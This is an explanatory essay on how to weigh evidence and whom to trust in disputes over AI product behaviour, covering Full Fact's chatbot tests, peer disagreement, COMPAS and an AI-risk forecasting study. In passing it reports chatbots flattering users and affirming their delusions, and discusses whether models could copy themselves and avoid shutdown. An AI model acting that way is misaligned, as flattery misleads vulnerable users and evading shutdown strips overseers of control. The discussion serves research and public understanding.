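# Trust, bad faith and power in disputes over evidence about AI products

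## What is disputed, and the ideas needed to follow the disputes

Disputes over evidence about AI products concern what a chatbot, coding assistant or other AI system does in use, such as whether it got worse, harmed someone or misbehaved in a test. The parties are usually the vendor (the company that makes or operates the product), its users, outside testers, journalists and officials. Hardly anyone outside the vendor can look inside the product, so people argue from samples of its output, and they tend to end up arguing about whoever collected the samples. Philosophers and statisticians have a small set of terms for such arguments, and one minor dispute from the summer of 2026 is enough to introduce most of them.

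### Full Fact and the chatbots

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about the rumours its reporters were investigating. Before each article came out, its reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. Full Fact put the question to five models: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5, three versions of Google's Gemini, and Grok 4, the chatbot on the social network X. It asked again after publishing the article, to see whether the models' answers reflected the correction.

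On 28 August Full Fact published a list of 39 "major" errors from the first five months. Three of the five models accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok and ChatGPT placed a fire near Glasgow Central Station in Tel Aviv. Thirty-three of the entries date from before the relevant fact check and six from after it. A single entry can cover up to four models. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The questions were also harder than average, because they were about claims that professional fact-checkers had thought worth investigating.

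X did not respond. OpenAI said Full Fact had not tested the consumer version of ChatGPT because it had used the API, the channel through which other software sends prompts to a model. It added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that the developer channel "isn't representative of how most people use AI". It said it had put the same claims to the Gemini website, where "they were consistently debunked". Full Fact said it had sampled several versions because it could not tell which one people get in the apps.

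This exchange mixes two questions. The first is how often the Gemini and ChatGPT apps give a wrong answer when someone asks about a new fake. The second is whether Full Fact's test can show this. Neither company disputed that the models had produced the listed answers. Most of what they said was about the second question, and a reader could accept all of those points and still not know how good the apps are.

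Google's objection about age is weak for part of the list, because nine of the 39 entries involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to what Full Fact described as Google's most recent generation. OpenAI's objection about links is partly fair. A model that could not open a link would have answered without receiving the picture, which is also a fault, but a different one from misjudging a picture.

The point about the developer channel is the serious one, and other researchers had already measured the channel's effect. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and through the consumer websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They ran seven systems on nine standard tests, five times each, between March and May 2026. The vendors are right that the channel matters. The systems' ranking by API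 score only partly predicted their ranking on the websites, with an average correlation of 0.52. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

On average, however, API answers were correct 3.4 percentage points more often, so the consumer products did slightly worse on these tests than the API, which the companies had called unrepresentative. This does not prove that Full Fact understated the problem, because Wang and colleagues switched off web search where they could, and search matters a great deal for a question about this week's rumour. They also could not confirm that the website and the API were serving exactly the same model.

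### Why AI products are hard to test from outside

A failed safety test is harder to reproduce with an AI product than with a kettle, which will usually fail again next week in another laboratory. There are several reasons for this, and they come up in nearly every dispute.

The output of AI products varies from run to run. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Wang and colleagues measured how often two runs of one question agreed in being right or wrong. On the websites the average was 94.8%, and for GPT 5.4 Thinking it was 90.9%, which means that about one pair of runs in eleven disagreed. In the autumn Full Fact followed its trial with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers to the 22 questions it analysed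 were reliable, but there were a handful of clear failures of consistency. Suppose an app gets some question wrong one time in ten. A vendor who re-asks it once will see a correct answer nine times in ten, and a vendor who re-asks it ten times will still see no error about a third of the time. A user with a screenshot of the fault and an engineer who cannot reproduce it may therefore both be honest.

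Versions and default settings also change without notice. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to a user who drifts into delusion or conspiracy theory. Another AI model played the user over 20 turns, starting from 14 opening prompts. Human graders and an AI grader marked each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating the delusion as true. The team compared its October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the API with an August run on the same prompts. In August, bad behaviour outweighed good roughly tenfold. In October, good outweighed bad by about as much, although the model's name had not changed. Fourteen prompts is a small sample, but a change that large is hard to attribute to chance, and it would have made accurate findings published in August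 badly wrong by October.

In the same study, the older ChatGPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, whereas ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. Testers therefore can't use a fixed correction to convert API results into consumer results. Wang and colleagues tried to find one. Consumer chatbots run with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the vendor, and the team added publicly circulating versions of these prompts to its API queries. The typical gap in accuracy between API and consumer results shrank from 6.5 points to 6.4.

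Whether chatbots are accurate also depends on what they are asked to do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published two days after Full Fact's list, reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test in which six consumer chatbots answered 150 multiple-choice questions a day, for two weeks, about that day's BBC News reports. The best three were right between 93.7% and 95.6% of the time. These findings don't contradict Full Fact. Picking the right detail of a BBC story from a list of options, for example, is a different task from deciding whether a stray photograph is fake.

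Personal settings can also change a product's answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT's voting advice with its memory of the user switched on and off. Outright endorsements of a candidate were rare (two in 576 answers), but the answers with memory differed significantly in structure from those without it. A tester with a new account may therefore be testing a version of the product that few regular users have.

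The vendor holds most of the logs and knows which version answered which request. Outsiders could get closer to the real product by testing the apps directly, but this is slow and may be forbidden. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages into ChatGPT by hand, and Wang and colleagues warn that platforms' terms of service may restrict the automated browsing their own method relied on. This somewhat weakens the complaint against Full Fact, since the developer channel is often the only one an outsider can use at scale.

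### Kinds of evidence, and how much they weigh

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Barnett, 2016) defines higher-order evidence, roughly, as evidence about evidence. First-order evidence is directly about the world. In the Full Fact case, the first-order evidence is the answers, such as Grok's verdict on the Ryanair picture. Full Fact collected them through an API, which is higher-order evidence because it affects how much we can learn about the apps from the answers.

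One piece of higher-order evidence can bear on another. Google sells Gemini, which is a reason for caution about Google's account of its own retest. Full Fact is building a benchmark of chatbots, so it has some stake in the finding that the public needs one. Both facts are higher-order evidence, and consistency requires giving both some weight. Barnett also points out that a person can have higher-order evidence without the first-order evidence. Most of the public is in that position, having heard that a charity found dozens of errors, or that Google disagrees, without seeing any of the answers.

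There are two ways to attack a piece of evidence, and Google used both. Rebutting means offering evidence that the conclusion is false. Google's report that its website debunked the same claims is a rebuttal. Undercutting means showing that the evidence does not support the conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. Google's complaint about the developer channel is an undercut. People often confuse the two. A successful undercut returns everyone to what they had reason to think before the test, but does not show that the product works.

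In probability theory, a prior probability is how likely a person thinks a claim is before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior probability is how likely they think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it links the prior to the posterior. The calculation is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

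Take the claim that the Gemini app often fails on fresh fakes, and suppose that somebody starts at 20%. (The numbers are invented.) They judge that errors like those on Full Fact's list had a 60% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Then:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds, or 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of about 43%. The same person then learns about the developer channel and decides that old models behind an API would have had a 50% chance of producing such errors even if the app were fine. The ratio drops to 1.2 and the posterior to about 23%, barely above the starting point. Undercutting moves the ratio towards 1, and at 1 the evidence does not change the odds. A rebuttal adds new evidence with a ratio below 1, which lowers the odds.

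Google's retest looks like weaker evidence than it sounds. Google ran it after Full Fact had made contact, and Full Fact had already seen several models switch to the right answer by citing its published articles. With such articles online, the Gemini website would probably have debunked many of the claims whether or not it had failed on them in the first hours. The retest would probably have come out the same either way, so it is contaminated evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Google may well be right about its app, but the retest is a poor test of how the app handles a rumour that nobody has checked yet.

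The same arithmetic helps explain polarisation, a lasting split in which groups hold opposed beliefs on a matter of fact although they share the evidence. Ordinary disagreement is much more common. Full Fact and Google, for example, did not share the evidence, because they were looking at different channels and at different dates. Different starting points are not enough to cause polarisation either. If a sceptic at odds of 1 to 4 and a believer at 4 to 1 see the same evidence and agree that its ratio is 3, both their odds rise, to 3 to 4 and 12 to 1. With enough informative evidence, they will end up close together. A lasting split usually requires disagreement about the ratios themselves, that is, about whose evidence deserves weight.

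### Facts, definitions and values

More evidence helps only if the dispute is about facts, and some disputes that look factual are about the meaning of a word. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a study by the company Forum AI, which had put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% of them contained a factual error. Both figures describe the same answers, but the first also counts bias and poor source selection as failures. The choice of what counts as failure can also change how good a product looks. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude has the best average score for the quality of its sources, but more than four in ten of its answers contain at least one false claim.

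Part of the dispute between Full Fact and OpenAI is of this kind. Full Fact used "ChatGPT" for a model reached through an API, while OpenAI meant the consumer product. Once both sides say which they mean, that part of the disagreement is resolved, but the factual question about the app remains.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about values. NewsGuard tests chatbots every month on false claims circulating online. According to its figures, quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of responses that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. If every response was either a refusal, a falsehood or an acceptable answer, the share of acceptable answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the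 changes behind these figures made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts but also amplified potentially dangerous falsehoods.

Two people can agree on every number in NewsGuard's table and still disagree about whether the products got worse. Someone who thinks a confident falsehood about a vaccine does far more damage than a refusal will say they did, while someone who mostly minds being refused an answer will say they didn't.

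## Whom to trust when experts disagree

Few people who read Full Fact's list of chatbot errors and Google's reply will run their own tests. Most will instead decide whom to believe, and that choice will largely determine what they think of the product.

Trusting someone on a question means relying on their word without checking it, and a person can deserve trust in one respect but not another. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence, or more plainly competence, honesty and goodwill. Google's engineers are surely more competent about Gemini than a fact-checking charity is. That doesn't establish that they report their findings honestly, or that they have goodwill, which here means caring about the reader's interests when choosing what to test and publish. A company that publishes only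 true statements can still lack goodwill if it runs only the tests it expects to pass.

In an argument, people easily confuse doubts about competence, honesty and goodwill. Google's complaint about the developer channel, if it is right, counts against Full Fact's competence as a tester of apps, not its honesty. Google's commercial interest in Gemini is a reason to ask about the company's honesty and goodwill, but it does not make Google's engineers less competent.

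### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The layperson has no opinions about the field, or none firm enough to use, so he cannot judge the experts by comparing their answers with his own. Jurors face a similar problem when two eyewitnesses disagree. They did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looked for similar evidence about experts and listed five sources: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their track records.

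The experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice has no way of judging. For example, a reader can understand the claim that API rankings only partly predict website rankings and still have no idea whether Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation properly. The novice can, however, watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves her rival's points unanswered, this "dialectical superiority" is some sign of greater expertise. By that standard, Google and Full Fact do about equally well, and X, which did not reply to Full Fact, does worst. The sign is weak, though, because a company may stay silent for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Goldman is even more wary of quick and smooth answers, since coached witnesses and skilled debaters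 can produce them without knowing much.

Goldman argues that the number of experts on each side matters only if the experts are at least partly independent of each other. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling the followers. American courts relied on something like counting experts from 1923 to 1993, when the test for scientific testimony was whether its basis had gained "general acceptance" in the field.

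His proof uses the likelihood ratio. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim. Then:

ratio for both = ratio for X alone × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the last factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is 80% in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right, for instance because Y ran a separate test or checked X's reasoning for mistakes.

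Whether a second verdict is independent can make a large difference. In the earlier example about the Gemini app, evidence with a ratio of 3 raised a person's confidence from 20% to 43%. If that evidence was one tester's verdict, a second tester who merely repeats it leaves the person at 43%, while one who reached it independently, with the same ratio, brings them to 69%. Anyone who read about NewsGuard's figures in both beSpacific and Axios had only one piece of evidence, since both outlets were reporting the same measurements.

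Goldman's argument has drawn two main replies. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice who knows nothing about whether the experts influenced each other may assume, until something shows otherwise, that they did not. Goldman answered that people who work in one field very often have a teacher or a leading figure in common, and that novices know this. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, goes further and denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless. He agrees that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Non-independent opinions can be informative if, for example, followers choose their guru carefully after watching several candidates. A novice who is unsure how good the guru is can then learn something from the size of the following and who is in it. Goldman's formula leaves this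 out because it treats the weight of the guru's opinion as already fixed.

When a hundred engineers repost one colleague's complaint about a coding assistant, the reposts may be evidence that the colleague is usually worth listening to, but they are not a hundred separate observations of the fault.

Third-party appraisals include degrees, job titles and accreditation. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because a university certifies people who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic claims that the certifiers accept. These appraisals therefore have the same weakness as head counts. A whole profession can certify its members for skills they lack, and Goldman cites a critique by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that found this in much of the mental health profession.

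Evidence about interests is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anybody lying, since companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked good, or left disappointing results unpublished. Whatever the cause, a favourable conclusion from a company study is weaker evidence if nearly all company studies reach one.

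People generally apply Goldman's rule about interests more broadly than he states it. A novice may prefer the unbiased expert if there is excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of bias in the other, and nothing else to go on. Disputes about AI products rarely meet these conditions, because critics also have careers, funders and causes that could bias them. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because an outsider cannot detect it by comparing one member with another.

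Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of the five. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answers when she gives them may be able to check them afterwards, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (novices can assess it too) later. Hardly anyone now can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there that day will be able to tell. A person who keeps getting such things right in advance must know something that others do not. The evidence is especially good when there were many possible answers, as when a mechanic picks out the one repair that gets a car running, because luck is then an unlikely explanation.

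Track records are hard to come by. A juror cannot research the career of an expert witness. An AI product may also change before anyone checks an expert's claim about it, as ChatGPT-5 did between August and October 2025. Track records are therefore most useful where someone has kept dated copies of the output or the vendor later confirms what happened.

Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have no hope of working out the answer themselves, which is why Goldman and his successors turned to judging the experts, but it doubts that judging the experts reliably leads novices to better justified beliefs either. In a dispute like the one over the Gemini app, Goldman's sources of evidence can at least rule out some bad reasons for taking a side, such as the number of reposts.

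### When equally good judges disagree

Experts themselves face a different problem when they disagree. Two engineers who respect each other's judgement may study the same logs and reach opposite conclusions. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers and have argued for about twenty years over how each should respond on learning of the disagreement.

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the best-known example. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both have long and equally good records at this. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Most people think each friend should become much less sure of their own answer and regard the two as about equally likely.

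*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends a general version of this verdict, called the equal-weight view. Elga defines a peer as someone I think is as likely as I am to be right if we disagree. The argument relies on this definition and on a premise philosophers call Independence, that I may not use the disputed reasoning to judge how reliable my opponent is. I can't say "my share is $43, she says $45, so she must have slipped", because we disagree about whether it is $43. But I may point out that she has had four glasses of wine. If nothing of that kind separates us, I have no reason left to favour my own answer, and should think it no more likely to be right than hers.

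Elga supports this with a thought experiment. Two friends who think themselves equally good judges watch a long series of close horse races without learning the official results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that he is right each time they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, he should expect to have been right in about seventy, and could conclude that he is the better judge. That conclusion is absurd, because he has learned only that they disagreed, so Elga infers that the extra confidence was never justified.

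Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence makes a hypothesis quite unlikely. You read it correctly and put the probability at 20%, while I misread it and say 80%. On the equal-weight view, we should both move to 50%, whatever the evidence had been. Kelly finds it hard to believe that the person who made the mistake and the person who didn't should move equally far.

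The case is worse when we both misread the evidence. Suppose it supports 30%, but you conclude 70% and I conclude 90%. We share our estimates and settle on the average, 80%. On the equal-weight view, 80% is now the reasonable thing for us to believe, although neither of us had a good reason to believe it before and all we did was share our estimates.

Kelly's alternative is the total-evidence view, on which what people should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original, first-order evidence and the higher-order evidence that a competent person read it differently. Neither kind always outweighs the other. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom independently judge it unsound. After all those verdicts, it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain, even though she is right. But after the first,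 she should lose only a little confidence, because a proof is very strong evidence and one person's failure to see that it is correct does not cancel it.

Both views allow me to reject an absurd answer. Suppose a friend says each person's share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Kelly's explanation is that the size of the bill is overwhelming first-order evidence against her answer. Elga's is that, before doing any arithmetic, I would have expected to be the one who was right if her answer struck me as insane.

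Kelly and Elga disagree mainly about whether good reasoning can entitle someone to more confidence when, from the inside, it feels just like bad reasoning. Kelly thinks it can. He replies to the horse-race argument that he never claimed everybody may favour their own answer by some fixed margin, only that the person who has judged the evidence well may hold firm. Elga responds in advance that this does not help, because comparing verdicts gives the better judge no sign of being the better judge. Kelly accepts that people can't fully tell how well they have reasoned, which is why he says even the successful mathematician should become somewhat less confident.

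*From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary* challenges the step from Independence to splitting the difference. As usually worded, Independence limits what I may use to assess my opponent's credentials. It takes a further argument to show that I must also set aside the original evidence when I decide what to believe. *More hope for conciliationism* replies that a conciliatory view probably does follow if evidence about one's own fallibility should affect one's beliefs at all. The question remains open, which is awkward for conciliationists, because their view requires them to be less sure of it when good philosophers reject it. Christensen accepted this in an interview with the philosophy website 3:16 AM and admitted to being "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

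Real disputes seldom involve peers in Elga's sense. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is clever and honest but wrong about most of these, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion if they differ. Elga uses this to answer the objection that his view would make everybody suspend judgement on everything controversial. He accepts that people will then defer mostly to those who already share their outlook, though a community whose members all discount opinions far from their own may find it hard to correct a shared mistake.

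Google and Full Fact had looked at different answers, so they were not peers in the strict sense. They would have needed to share their prompts, dates and model versions before either had reason to move halfway toward the other's view. Even so, each needs grounds independent of the dispute for discounting the other. Google should not rate Full Fact a worse tester merely because it found Gemini unreliable, and Google's denial is not proof to Full Fact that the company is hiding something. The complaint about the developer channel is independent in this sense, because someone with no opinion about Gemini could make it.

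### Same data, different answers

The philosophers assume in their cases that capable people can look at the same evidence and disagree without anybody cheating. Several research projects have measured how often this happens.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams chose their own statistical methods, commented on one another's plans and could then revise their own. Their estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found statistically significantly higher odds for darker-skinned players, and nine found no statistically significant effect. Neither the analysts'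 prior beliefs nor their expertise explained much of the variation in the estimates.

If one picks two of those 29 teams at random, there is a 44% chance that one found a significant effect and the other didn't. It is therefore quite ordinary for two analyses of a question like this to give opposite answers. Such a disagreement would be nearly as likely between two honest teams as between an honest and a dishonest one, so it is very weak evidence of dishonesty, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

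Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*. They asked 73 teams to use international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models. About 25% showed a significant negative effect, 17% a significant positive effect, and 58% no clear effect. The researchers recorded every analytical decision they could identify, but these decisions accounted for only a small part of the variation in results.

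Critics have since weakened both results somewhat. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the football data and argued that the teams had answered different questions. Some asked whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, for example, while others asked whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall. Once Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one precise question, the results fell within a narrow range. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in the letter *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that a tiny change can flip whether an estimate counts as significant, and that most teams in the immigration study had found that immigration makes little difference either way.

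The criticism most relevant to trust came partly from inside the project. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024) compared the teams' results with a survey of attitudes that the researchers had filled in before starting. Teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for welfare, and teams who opposed it tended to report more negative ones. Other participants, acting as referees, also gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. These findings weaken the conclusion that honest analysts' results differ only at random. They do not show that any team set out to deceive, since a researcher who tries several reasonable models may stop at the one that looks right.

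The practical lesson for readers of a dispute about an AI product is to ask how the answer changes under other reasonable choices of analysis before asking about anyone's character. In the football study, the spread of results was visible only because 29 teams had published their work. But most product disputes have at most two analyses, one from the critic and one from the vendor.

### COMPAS, where both sides were right

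The clearest case of experts answering different questions is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, which accused the program of bias against Black defendants. The reporters had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

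Northpointe, the vendor, replied that July in *COMPAS Risk Scales*, by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. It argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for every defendant, and that COMPAS scores did. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend.

Goldman's tests would not have helped a novice much here. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Northpointe was selling its product and ProPublica was defending its story. Both also gave detailed arguments with correct numbers.

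Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* why both could be correct. Four quantities matter. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the program nevertheless flags, and was ProPublica's measure. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who do reoffend whom it misses. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, and was Northpointe's measure. For any group and any program:

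FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

This follows from the definitions. The program correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the whole group that is falsely flagged, and dividing that by 1−p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose the program meets Northpointe's standard, with a PPV of 0.6 in both groups, and misses 35% of reoffenders in each. Half of the first group reoffends, and 40% of the second. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, 500 reoffend and the program flags 325 of them. These correct flags are only 60% of the total, so the program also wrongly flags about 217 people, or 43% of the 500 who do not reoffend. Out of 1,000 people in the second group, it correctly flags 260 and wrongly flags about 173, or 29% of the 600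 who do not reoffend. The gap between 43% and 29% comes from the base rates alone. Unless the base rates are equal or the program predicts perfectly, no adjustment can equalise the PPV, the share of reoffenders missed and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) had independently proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

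Each side was therefore right under its own definition of fairness, and finding out which was more honest would not have settled the dispute. But the identity is a weaker defence of COMPAS than people sometimes claim. The real gap was about 21 points, against 14 in the example, partly because COMPAS missed 48% of white reoffenders and only 28% of Black ones. The base rates are also open to question, since they count new charges rather than new crimes, and police do not catch everyone equally often. Outsiders could work this out because ProPublica had published its data.

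### Adversarial collaboration and AI risk

ProPublica and Northpointe each chose a measure before speaking to the other. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree instead design a decisive test together, roughly as *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes it. They must agree on definitions before they see any results. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) needed a definition of "rigidity", a word used mainly as an insult. The researchers wanted to test three competing hypotheses about whether people of some political persuasions hold their beliefs more rigidly than others. They defined rigidity as changing one's beliefs less in response to evidence, filed their plans in advance, and ran two studies with 6,181 Americans in all.

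A well-known attempt to use the method on AI addressed a much larger question than whether a chatbot got worse. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this very unlikely. A catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group were specialists in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists.

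The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

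Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The organisers therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most of the answers were due by 2030. They measured a crux by how far its answer would move someone's estimate on average. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might give an event a one in five chance, and expect to drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. At least half the participants in each group had at least one question that was about as informative as this or more so.

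One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics had little faith in theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups' other strong cruxes barely overlapped. The concerned group cared most about research on making AI systems follow human intentions, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic effects and general progress in AI abilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes for both.

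The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

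Rosenberg and colleagues found a difference in outlook behind this, much like the one between Ann and Beth. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on interviews about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts such disputes by whether they concern definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. A belief about how fast the world changes is hard to test directly under any of those headings. Another strong crux in each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The organisers think this is mostly because a change of mind among people one respects would signal new information. That is reasonable, but it also means that the members' opinions were not fully independent, so 11 people agreeing should count for less than 11 separate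 judgements.

The study was small, and it selected people because they disagreed strongly, which may have favoured stubborn people. Open Philanthropy funded it and helped to find the concerned participants. The study is good evidence that long, well-informed and polite argument can leave a disagreement unchanged, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens.

Non-experts can now check some of the forecasters' shorter-term predictions, which makes those predictions exoteric in Goldman's sense. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute revisited a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI specialists had predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. It happened in July 2025. Both groups should lose some credibility on how quickly AI improves, the superforecasters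 more so because their estimate was further off. The result is weaker evidence about who is right on catastrophe, because the sceptics of 2023 already expected AI to overtake humans at most intellectual work and still thought that people would survive it.

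## Motivated reasoning and how to tell it from reasonable doubt

Eight weeks of argument about AI risk changed hardly anyone's mind. One possible explanation is that the other side believes what it wants to believe. People say the same in disputes about AI products, claiming that the vendor's engineers can't see a fault because their pay depends on not seeing it, or that a critic sees faults everywhere because she has built a career on them. This is sometimes true, but it is just as easy to say about someone who has good reasons to doubt a surprising result. Many of the experiments that people cite as evidence of motivated reasoning can't distinguish it from reasonable doubt.

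### What motivated reasoning is

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda counted both as motives, but "motivated reasoning" now usually refers to the directional kind.

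Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can. Their wish affects which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind as they build the case. For example, a student who wants to think she will do well may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones. She doesn't notice the selection, so she keeps what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

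Motivated reasoning is different from lying. A spokesman who says that a model has not changed, while believing that it has, is lying. He isn't lying if he has talked himself into believing that it hasn't. Ordinary error is different too, because it doesn't favour any particular conclusion. An engineer who misreads a column of figures would have misread it whichever product the figures supported. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking mainly for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis, and it doesn't require wanting the hypothesis to be true. An engineer who suspects the cache may look only at the cache logs, even though she would be just as happy to find the fault elsewhere.

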